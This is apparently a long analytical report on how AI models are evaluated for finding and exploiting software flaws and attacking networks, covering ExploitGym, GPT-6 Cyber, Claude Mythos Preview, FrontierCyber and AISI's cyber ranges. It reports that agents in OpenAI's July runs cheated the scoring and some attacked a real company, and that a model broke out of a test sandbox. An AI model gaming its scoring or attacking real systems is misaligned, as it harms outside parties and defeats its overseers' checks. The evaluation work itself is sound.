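Ordinary users already have the mitigations in the test. Address randomization loads a program at an unpredictable place in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Another mitigation puts a secret value next to sensitive data and stops the program if that value changes. V8 has a sandbox that limits what an attacker can reach after corrupting part of its memory. The test also randomizes the kernel's location and restricts the features that an unprivileged program can use.

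With these defences on, Mythos Preview again solved 45 (29%) of the 157 tasks it had solved before. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 solved 3 of its 54, and the other four models solved none of theirs. The defences stopped most of the exploits but a smaller share of the best model's, which suggests that they protect less well as models improve.

The losses also varied by target. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 V8 exploits (45%), compared with 25 of 107 (23%) in ordinary programs. GPT-5.5 kept 3 of 27 (11%) in V8 and 8 of 22 (36%) in the kernel.

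These figures probably make the mitigations look somewhat more effective than they are. A model that solves a task once may fail on a second try even if nothing has changed, and the researchers did not repeat the tasks with the mitigations off to see how often this happens. They also did not retry the tasks that a model had failed, though it might have solved a few of them.

In one V8 task, GPT-5.4 started with five lines of code that crashed only a special version of V8 used by the engine's developers. In the normal version, the same lines produced a harmless error message. The agent found that the underlying flaw could expose memory it should not have been able to read, and built on that until it could run its own code. Someone reported the flaw after the model's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer. With the mitigations back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer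 run code.

### GPT-6 Cyber's score

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model trained specifically to find flaws and confirm that they can be exploited. Only approved customers can use it. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026).

The 48.5% score and Mythos Preview's 17.5% come from different versions of the test, so they don't establish that the best score nearly tripled in six months. Results for GPT-5.5 show how much the version can matter. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 13.4% for that model, while OpenAI reported 25.95% in June 2026, as cited in VPN Central's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster*.

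The check for the intended flaw may explain most of this difference. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines an incident during OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July, notes that OpenAI's version of the test omitted that check. Without the check, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23% in Wang and colleagues' test, close to OpenAI's figure. More time per task or better tools could also have raised the score.

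OpenAI then changed the test. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, reports results from a "new internal implementation" with better isolation and stricter monitoring, but does not explain how the new version decides whether an attempt has succeeded. The new version seems to give lower scores. In June, OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, yet the November figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber is only 32.1%. These results are consistent only if the test became harder or its scoring stricter after June.

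The safest comparison is therefore between the two scores that OpenAI published together, 32.1% and 48.5%, a rise of about half from one specialized model to the next. Progress since the spring also looks real, because GPT-5.5 scored at most 26% on the more generous June version and GPT-6 Cyber scored almost twice that on what appears to be a harder one. The comparison between GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos Preview is much less clear.

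Bot Mutiny reports that in OpenAI's test on a larger set of Linux flaws, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of those (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model, built exploits for 166 using the same supporting software. Some of that gap may be because GPT-5.6 Sol refused more often. In a separate OpenAI test of advanced security requests, it completed 2% even for approved defenders, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

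### How many of the tasks are solvable

Many ExploitGym tasks have no solution, so a score of 48.5% does not mean that the model failed about half the tasks it could have solved. The researchers used real flaws without knowing whether each one could lead to a working exploit, and they acknowledge that some cannot.

METR reports that the ExploitGym team estimates this share at 30–40%. The estimate seems to come from an email exchange described in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post that METR links to. The team told the post's author that they think 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with mitigations off, so the two reports are probably based on the same estimate.

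If the estimate is right, even a perfect agent would score only 60–70%. Dividing GPT-6 Cyber's score by the solvable share gives its success rate on the tasks that can be solved:

- If 70% are solvable, 48.5 / 0.70 = 69%.
- If 60% are solvable, 48.5 / 0.60 = 81%.

The same calculation puts Mythos Preview's result from May at 25–29%.

The range of 69–81% assumes that every success used the intended flaw. If OpenAI's new version of the test still doesn't check this, some of the 48.5% may come from tasks that are impossible by the intended route. In the original study, 57% of the flags that GPT-5.5 captured came through the intended flaw. If the same were true of GPT-6 Cyber, its score would fall to about 28%, or 40–46% of the solvable tasks.

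The calculation also assumes that the mitigations were off, since fewer tasks are solvable with them on. They were probably at least partly off, because in August OpenAI described another benchmark as harder than ExploitGym on the grounds that it keeps more defences on, including the V8 sandbox. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* gives the number of tasks as 869 instead of 898, but the difference is too small to change these percentages much.

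The estimate of the maximum score is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody has a working exploit for every task, so the estimate depends on judging which flaws look impossible to exploit, and a better attacker might prove those judgments wrong. At least one model solved 27% of the tasks in the original study, so the evidence from May is consistent with a wide range of maximum scores. Even so, the benchmark has less room for improvement than its scores suggest. By this estimate, GPT-6 Cyber is only 12 to 22 percentage points below the maximum.

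METR found that agents stuck on unsolvable tasks in OpenAI's July runs looked for ways to cheat the scoring, which led some of them to attack a real company.

### What the other benchmarks measure

CyberGym uses software flaws from 188 projects and mainly tests whether an agent can make the program crash. By mid-2026 it barely distinguished the leading models. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 85.6%, according to VPN Central, while they were more than 13 points apart on ExploitGym. Similarly, the research organisation Epoch AI says Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in writing exploits was hard to see until newer tests came out.

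ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers only V8 but is more demanding than ExploitGym. The agent gets less information about the flaw, faces more defences, and has 300 turns in the standard version. With 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber, though OpenAI found that the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so a tight limit may hurt it more.

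In September 2026 the Indian news site Mathrubhumi reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the harder test. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialized version, scored less than half on ExploitGym, probably because ExploitGym includes many flaws that may be impossible to exploit, as well as kernel flaws and a wide range of ordinary programs that ExploitBench leaves out.

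CVE-Bench and BountyBench each contain 40 flaws, mostly in web applications such as online shops and content management systems. Exploiting these flaws usually depends more on the application's logic, for example a missing check on who is requesting a file, than on the layout of memory. Bollwerk's *ExploitBench*, a security firm's review, reports that the best agents in the original CVE-Bench study succeeded on up to 13% of its tasks. That figure is now old and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

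BountyBench uses flaws for which companies have paid rewards, and it tests detecting, exploiting and fixing a flaw as separate tasks. This shows whether an agent that can exploit a flaw can also fix it.

### Unknown flaws and defended systems

ExploitGym gives the agent the flaw, so its scores don't show whether the agent could have found it. BountyBench has detection tasks, but its systems contain flaws that people have already found and reported.

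The benchmarks also don't show that an agent could break into a defended system in use. In ExploitGym, nobody monitors the target, and a crash only delays the agent until the target is reset. On a company's server, repeated crashes might alert the staff. The kernel tasks start with the agent already running code on the machine, so they test whether it can gain higher privileges, not whether it can get in. The V8 tasks leave out the rest of the browser, including the outer barrier between web pages and the computer. Even a V8 exploit that works with all the tested mitigations on would usually need another flaw to take over someone's laptop. The benchmark doesn't include phones or Windows computers.

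Against a real target, success would also depend on whether the owner had installed the fix. In Wang and colleagues' tests, successful exploits took Mythos Preview an average of 55 minutes and took GPT-5.5 an average of 50. Many organisations take days or weeks to install an update, so an attacker with such a model could have a working exploit long before those organisations are protected.

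## Finding unknown flaws in widely used software

In a discovery test, the agent gets third-party software, usually the current version, and has to find a flaw itself. Memorization is less of a concern than on ExploitGym, because a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, should not appear in the model's training data. The tests also give the software's maintainers flaws they can fix.

### How a discovery test works

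*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested that model. The model works as an agent on a machine with no internet access that contains the program being tested and its source code. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to check. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a demonstration that others can repeat. Many agents work at once, each on a different file so that they don't keep finding the same flaw. A final agent discards reports of real flaws that would affect almost nobody.

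How easily testers can confirm a report depends on the kind of flaw. When a program writes to memory it shouldn't touch, as in the example of the overlong caption, standard tools detect the error automatically. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. The same tools don't detect flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets some people in without a password. Someone has to work out what the program was supposed to do, so false reports are harder to rule out.

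People then judge how serious the flaw is. For example, a flaw that lets a stranger take over a server is more serious than one that lets a logged-in user crash it. Anthropic sends reports of the most serious flaws to professional security contractors, who check them before the maintainers see them.

Unless false reports are filtered out, maintainers waste time on them. In May 2025, the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, but the model produced roughly 50 false reports for each real one, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*. Specialized agents improved on this within months. By late 2025, Google's Big Sleep had a public list of more than 70 flaws in projects such as SQLite and FFmpeg.

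### Coordinated disclosure

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. If the flaw is in a home router, for example, the delay gives the manufacturer a chance to fix it before attackers can use the published details, and the prospect of publication puts pressure on the manufacturer to act.

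Anthropic waits up to 135 days (90 plus 45) after maintainers receive a report of a flaw before publishing the details. The contractors have to check serious reports before they are sent, so a flaw can stay secret for more than 135 days after the model finds it.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a published fix provides a roadmap to the flaw. In a test described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol had to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code. The model found that the sandbox's developers had added a fix to their public source code 55 minutes before the test began, and that the installed version lacked it. It used the fix to develop a working exploit within five hours of the fix appearing. Ordinary users got the fix in a new release four days later.

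Secrecy also delays outside checking. When Anthropic announced its results in April 2026, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic could describe only a few. For some of the others, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of its report on the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. A match proves that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the flaw is as serious as Anthropic reported.

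### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Carlini and colleagues describe three of the fixed or partly fixed cases in detail:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.
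- In FFmpeg, the video software, it found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and years of automated testing had missed. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found other flaws too. The researchers think this one would be difficult to exploit.
- In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw that let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The model found the flaw and wrote the exploit in several hours, without human help after the initial request.

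Anthropic also compared models on about a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data from outside. The older model, Opus 4.6, produced about 250 to 275 minor crashes and one more serious one. Mythos Preview produced 595 minor crashes, a handful of more serious ones, and ten cases in which it gained full control over what the program did next. The models differed more in how serious their results were than in how many crashes they found.

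The number of flaws found in Firefox increased similarly. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mythos Preview found 271, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may have spent more on the second search, so the 12-to-1 ratio does not measure the difference in skill.

### Phones and databases in FrontierCyber

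A company can search software of its own choice to show that its model finds flaws. The results are hard to compare with anyone else's because, as Irregular points out, they depend on the target, the tools, the timing and luck. FrontierCyber instead gives every model the same systems and goals.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) with safeguards off. While attempting them, it found several zero-days in real products. One let someone with a read-only account on a widely used database server run commands on the underlying machine. Irregular estimated that an experienced specialist would need several days to find and exploit this flaw. Another, in current phones from a major manufacturer, let a malicious app, once the user had installed it, read, change or delete other apps' files.

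The older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of these flaws, so finding them did not show a new level of ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this next-generation model solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) on the same version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's zero-days included one in another open-source database that let an attacker with network access run code on the server.

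Some challenges use old versions of software with known flaws, so solving one is not always a new discovery. The difficulty ratings are also rough. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of those rated medium and 39% of those rated hard. Neither model solved any rated elite, the top band, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### GPT-6 Cyber in Firefox and Linux

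OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought. This is unusually good evidence because Firefox's own maintainers judged the severity. Bot Mutiny reports that they also began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

The model's 948 Linux exploits come from an automated system that searches the kernel, confirms each flaw, tries to exploit it and writes a fix. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of one run at $1.2 million. That is about $1,280 per exploited flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. The figure covers only model use, not building the system or reviewing its output. At least ten of the exploitation techniques were new, and human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them, according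 to an Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

All 948 exploits give administrator rights to someone already running code on the machine. Like the exploits in ExploitGym's kernel tasks, they would not give an outsider access to the machine.

It is less clear how many of these flaws were secret when OpenAI announced the result. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of them were under public discussion. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the Linux developers. That is also about a third of 948, so both figures may describe the same flaws. If so, OpenAI had not yet told the developers about most of the exploitable ones in early November.

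### Forescout's comparison of models

Forescout, which sells security products, tested 50 models in 2025 and found that 55% failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026 it tested eight newer models. All eight completed both research tasks, and four built a working exploit for the easier of two exploitation tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, also completed the harder one.

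The models did improve, but these percentages exaggerate how much. The 50 models tested in 2025 included weak ones sold on criminal forums. For 2026, Forescout chose eight models that were either updated versions of the previous year's best performers or had done well on other tests. It also gave the new models a command line and let them work alone, while in 2025 a researcher had passed instructions back and forth by hand. One of the four failures in 2026 was a refusal by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

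The tasks were short practice programs with known flaws, so Forescout added a more realistic test. It removed some of the easier flaws from an old version of OpenNDS, which runs the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks, and gave each model five runs to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code remotely. Of the 40 runs, 5 succeeded, 7 found nothing that qualified and 28 reported flaws that did not exist or could not be exploited. Kimi K2.5, which had passed all four practice tasks, gave false reports in all five runs.

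Only one of the five successes was a new discovery, a serious flaw that Opus 4.6 found and Forescout's own researchers had missed. The other four runs found a flaw that Forescout had published in 2023. The models described it as affecting a different area of memory from the one Forescout had identified. The public description does the same for some versions, so the models may have been partly remembering it.

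Forescout then ran a specialized set of agents on the latest version of OpenNDS. Conventional scanning tools and the agents produced 72 alerts. The agents dismissed 66, and a further AI check using a running copy of the program dismissed four more. The remaining two were real, previously unknown flaws. A later modification brought the study's total of new OpenNDS flaws to four.

Forescout concludes that companies should urgently improve their ability to see every device on their networks, which is a service it sells. This commercial interest doesn't affect the test results. However, the change from 93% failing to half succeeding is a poor measure of a year's progress.

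### Whether Anthropic overstated the Mythos results

Anthropic chose which of its discoveries to describe, and it benefits if people think its model is exceptionally capable. It says that it can discuss only flaws that maintainers have fixed, and that the exploits it can publish are the simplest ones. Outsiders can't check this until the other reports are public. But selective reporting can't explain the results on the thousand open-source projects, because every model had one run at each entry point and Anthropic counted the failures. Mythos Preview also ranked first of seven models on ExploitGym, which academics designed, and did well in AISI's own tests.

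Many of the individual discoveries can fairly be called autonomous, but the project as a whole relied on people. The model worked alone on the FreeBSD flaw, and Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. The most alarming browser example, a web page that could take over the visitor's whole computer, involved more human help. The model found the first flaws and built the initial exploit, and researchers then worked with it to extend the attack. Staff also chose the targets and built the system that ran the agents.

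Anthropic's case is weakest on severity. Anthropic says it has over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity, if the model's ratings are right. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports, giving the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and one within a level of it in 98%. That is good agreement, but Anthropic sends the reports it considers most serious for review, so the sample may not represent the rest. The agreement is also weaker evidence if the contractors saw the model's ratings before choosing their own. The worst flaw from a thousand runs on OpenBSD would let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

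False reports seem to be a smaller problem, at least for memory errors, which tools can confirm automatically. Firefox's developers accepted hundreds of reports from Anthropic's models, which provides some outside support. The case is weaker for logic flaws, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledge they can't validate nearly as reliably.

GamingOnLinux (2026) reports that Mozilla, which benefited from the model, had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, also doubts that AI will discover entirely new kinds of flaw. This is compatible with Anthropic's main claim, which is about speed and scale, since few elite researchers exist and none has time to read every file in every important program.

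It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview was needed, since cheaper models can sometimes recognize the same flaws once someone points them to the right code. An independent research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, and the inexpensive open-weight model DeepSeek v3.2 found the published OpenNDS flaw in one of five runs.

However, recognizing a flaw in the right piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw, and a cheap model always flags that function but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The model would get a perfect score on a test that showed it only the flawed function, but running it on the whole program would produce about 500 false reports along with the real one.

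This reply is also limited, because Anthropic too pointed each of its agents at one file, and anyone can automate that step. If a tool can then discard the false reports, as it can for many memory errors, a cheaper model might find a good share of the same flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage is clearer in exploitation. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

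### Flaws found and flaws an attacker could use

News reports often give the number of flaws a model has found, but an attacker can use only some of them. The table compares the number found with the number an attacker can use, where both are available.

| Search | Found | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox | 22 vulnerabilities | 2 successes in several hundred attempts, on flaws in the JavaScript engine |
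| Mythos Preview, about 1,000 open-source projects | About 600 crashes | 10 cases of full control |
| Mythos Preview, Linux kernel, attacking from outside | Many flaws | None |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Linux kernel, starting on the machine | 1,724 flaws | 948 |

The share of findings that a model could exploit ranges from none to 55%, partly because the searches counted different things. A crash in the second row may not be a security problem. OpenAI's system, by contrast, had already confirmed the 1,724 flaws in the last row and made a separate effort to exploit each one.

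The attacker's starting point also matters. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. When it started from an ordinary account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work by making exploitation tedious to become weaker, because AI can do tedious work without tiring. They expect defences that impose a hard barrier to remain useful.

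Even a working exploit may fail against a particular company, because the company may not use the vulnerable feature or may have set up its systems so that outside input can't reach it. In FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra used a zero-day to run code in a browser with its content sandbox turned off, so the exploit would not be enough by itself against an ordinary user.

But one serious flaw can be enough for an attacker. The FreeBSD flaw let a stranger without a password take full control of a server, which would probably be worth more to a criminal than all 595 of the minor crashes.

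## Carrying an attack through a whole network

In the tests described so far, the agent attacked one program at a time. A real attacker often has to take over more than one machine. Suppose an intruder controls a receptionist's computer at a law firm. The client files are on a server that the receptionist's account can't open, so the intruder has to find a password or a flaw that leads to a second machine, and perhaps a third, before reaching them. A cyber range lets testers see whether an agent can do all this by itself.

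### What a range adds to single tasks

The steps in a range depend on each other. A password stored on one machine may be the only way into the next, and an agent that overlooks it gets no further, even if it could have completed the later steps. The agent also has to choose among many machines, most of which don't help it advance, and keep track of what it has learned over many hours. A long attack produces more text than a model can process at once, so the scaffold in AISI's range experiments condensed the record as it grew, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

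Small error rates also compound over long sequences. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time and can't retry will complete all 32 steps of a sequence only 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. A modest gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents do better than this calculation implies because they can retry, but only if they notice that something went wrong.

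### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent starts with no passwords and must reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. They include scouting the network, stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

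In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6. It did better mainly because it sometimes got past the point where both models tended to stop.

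Published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives AISI's first result, 2 successes in 10 attempts. A later AISI post gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (version) of Mythos Preview. The later figures are the better guide to what these models could do by May 2026. AISI doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's result changed, but one extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck.

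Even the rise from 3 to 6 for Mythos Preview is weak evidence by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more by chance nearly a fifth of the time. Results from AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, make a real improvement more likely. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed that range, while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

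The earlier failures on Cooling Tower are weak evidence of whether AI can attack industrial equipment, because both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck on the office computers that an attacker has to pass through first.

On AISI's expert-level single tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI concluded that attack skills are emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The similar results from two companies' models fit that explanation, but they don't rule out that both companies also trained for cyber skills.

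### How the token budget changes the result

AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. The number of steps they completed kept rising up to that limit, and AISI expects they would have completed more with a higher one. According to AISI, no model finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 12 times the 2.5 million tokens AISI allows on the shorter tasks it uses to track progress over time. Under that smaller limit, every model would have failed, and AISI could not have told from the success rate that some of them could take over the network.

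The minimum will probably fall as models need fewer tokens to do the same work. But even a limit of 100 million tokens may be too low for the newest models, which did better on cyber tasks with higher limits, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

### Measuring progress with time horizons

A range is a poor instrument for tracking progress over several years, because models can go quickly from failing it completely to saturating it. Time horizons cover a wider span of ability. METR introduced them for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and several groups have since applied the method to hacking:

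1. The testers collect tasks of different lengths. They time skilled people on each task or ask experts to estimate how long it would take.
2. They run a model on all the tasks and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that describes how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it crosses a chosen rate.
4. They repeat this for successive models to estimate how quickly the horizon doubles.

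Suppose a model succeeds on nearly all five-minute tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. Its horizon is 30 minutes at 80% success and two hours at 50%.

AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks, 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, imply very different growth. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year:

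- With d = 8, it grows 2^1.5 = 2.8 times a year.
- With d = 4.7, it grows 2^2.55 = 5.9 times a year.

After two years, the horizon would be 8 times as long at the slower rate and 34 times as long at the faster one. Models would go from handling one-hour tasks to handling 40-hour tasks in about three and a half years at the slower rate, or just over two years at the faster one.

Each estimate comes from a curve fitted to a small number of models, so a few strong new ones can change it a lot. The revision therefore doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. When AISI recalculated the February estimate leaving out each model in turn, it got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster rate doesn't depend on a single outlier.

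Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, which is too short to distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. Mythos Preview had a perfect record on the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

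Epoch AI measured the jump differently, by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. This supports AISI's finding that both models were above trend, but the index is only partly relevant to attacks on networks because most of its benchmarks test whether a model can write exploits.

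### The Lyptus study

The 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, also estimated doubling times. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, the study used 291 tasks and covered models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (2026). The table compares its doubling times with those from other studies. The annual growth follows from the formula above.

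| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2019 | Cyber | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, for models since late 2024, as analysed by AISI | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

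The recent estimates agree fairly well considering that the groups used different tasks, success rates and scaffolds. Lyptus and AISI both found faster recent progress, and the two newest models Lyptus tested were above both of its trend lines. The estimates aren't fully independent, though, because they cover many of the same models.

The lengths of the horizons agree much less well. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), which describes a forerunner of the Lyptus study, reported a 50% success horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Lyptus reported just over 3 hours for the best models of early 2026, about 30 times as long. That is roughly five doublings, which would take more than two years at the five-month rate Peters found. Less than a year separated the two groups of models, so much of the increase probably came from changes in method, such as better measurements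 of how long the tasks take humans.

The measured horizon also depends on the token limit. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. Because horizons vary this much, a doubling time is more informative than any single horizon, provided the testers use the same method for every model.

Lyptus also found that GLM-5, the newest open-weight model it tested, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. If that gap holds, anyone can download a model with a given level of skill about half a year after a closed model first reaches it.

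Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The people METR timed were more skilled than average engineers but less familiar with the code than a regular employee, so its task lengths could be too long or too short. METR also found that human time only partly predicts whether an AI succeeds. In AISI's tests, for example, Mythos Preview solved every task of 8 to 12 hours, but its newer version, with 40 times as many tokens, failed 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. That estimate may be too low, or linking many steps across a network may be harder for models than the hours indicate.

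### Zero Energy

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones for the agent to find. After models began to complete it, AISI built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and AISI planted no route through it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

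*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the network's defences outside AISI's own report. The corporate, management and research departments have separate systems of accounts, so a password from one should not open the others. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, which makes it harder to forge or read. The machines also run endpoint protection software, which detects and blocks suspicious activity.

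The agent started on a machine that could connect to the network but had no account on it. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. To prove success, it had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
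| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run does not count because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This is the model's running time, so it can't be compared with the 20 hours that AISI estimates a person would need for The Last Ones.

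The models also worked in ways AISI had not previously seen in its ranges. They formed hypotheses about a defended service, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones failed. They drew on cryptography and on detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

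Testing models on a range can reveal large differences that single tasks miss. In separate tests by Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores on individual network-attack challenges, at 94% and 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

A large token budget was necessary here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million-token limit that AISI has used for harder single tasks.

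Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. More importantly, the model attacked the same network, Zero Energy, in all twelve runs. The results are good evidence that it can reliably defeat that network, but they cover only one hardened network.

### Where Zero Energy was easier than intended

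AISI had misconfigured the range's router, which let the agents disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services directly, although AISI had intended them to take over the machines exposed to the outside world first.

This weakens the result, since the runs don't show that the models could have got in by the intended route. But the opening probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the range's other defences were still in place and GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same opening and still failed. Real networks also contain mistakes that their owners don't know about, and attackers have to find them.

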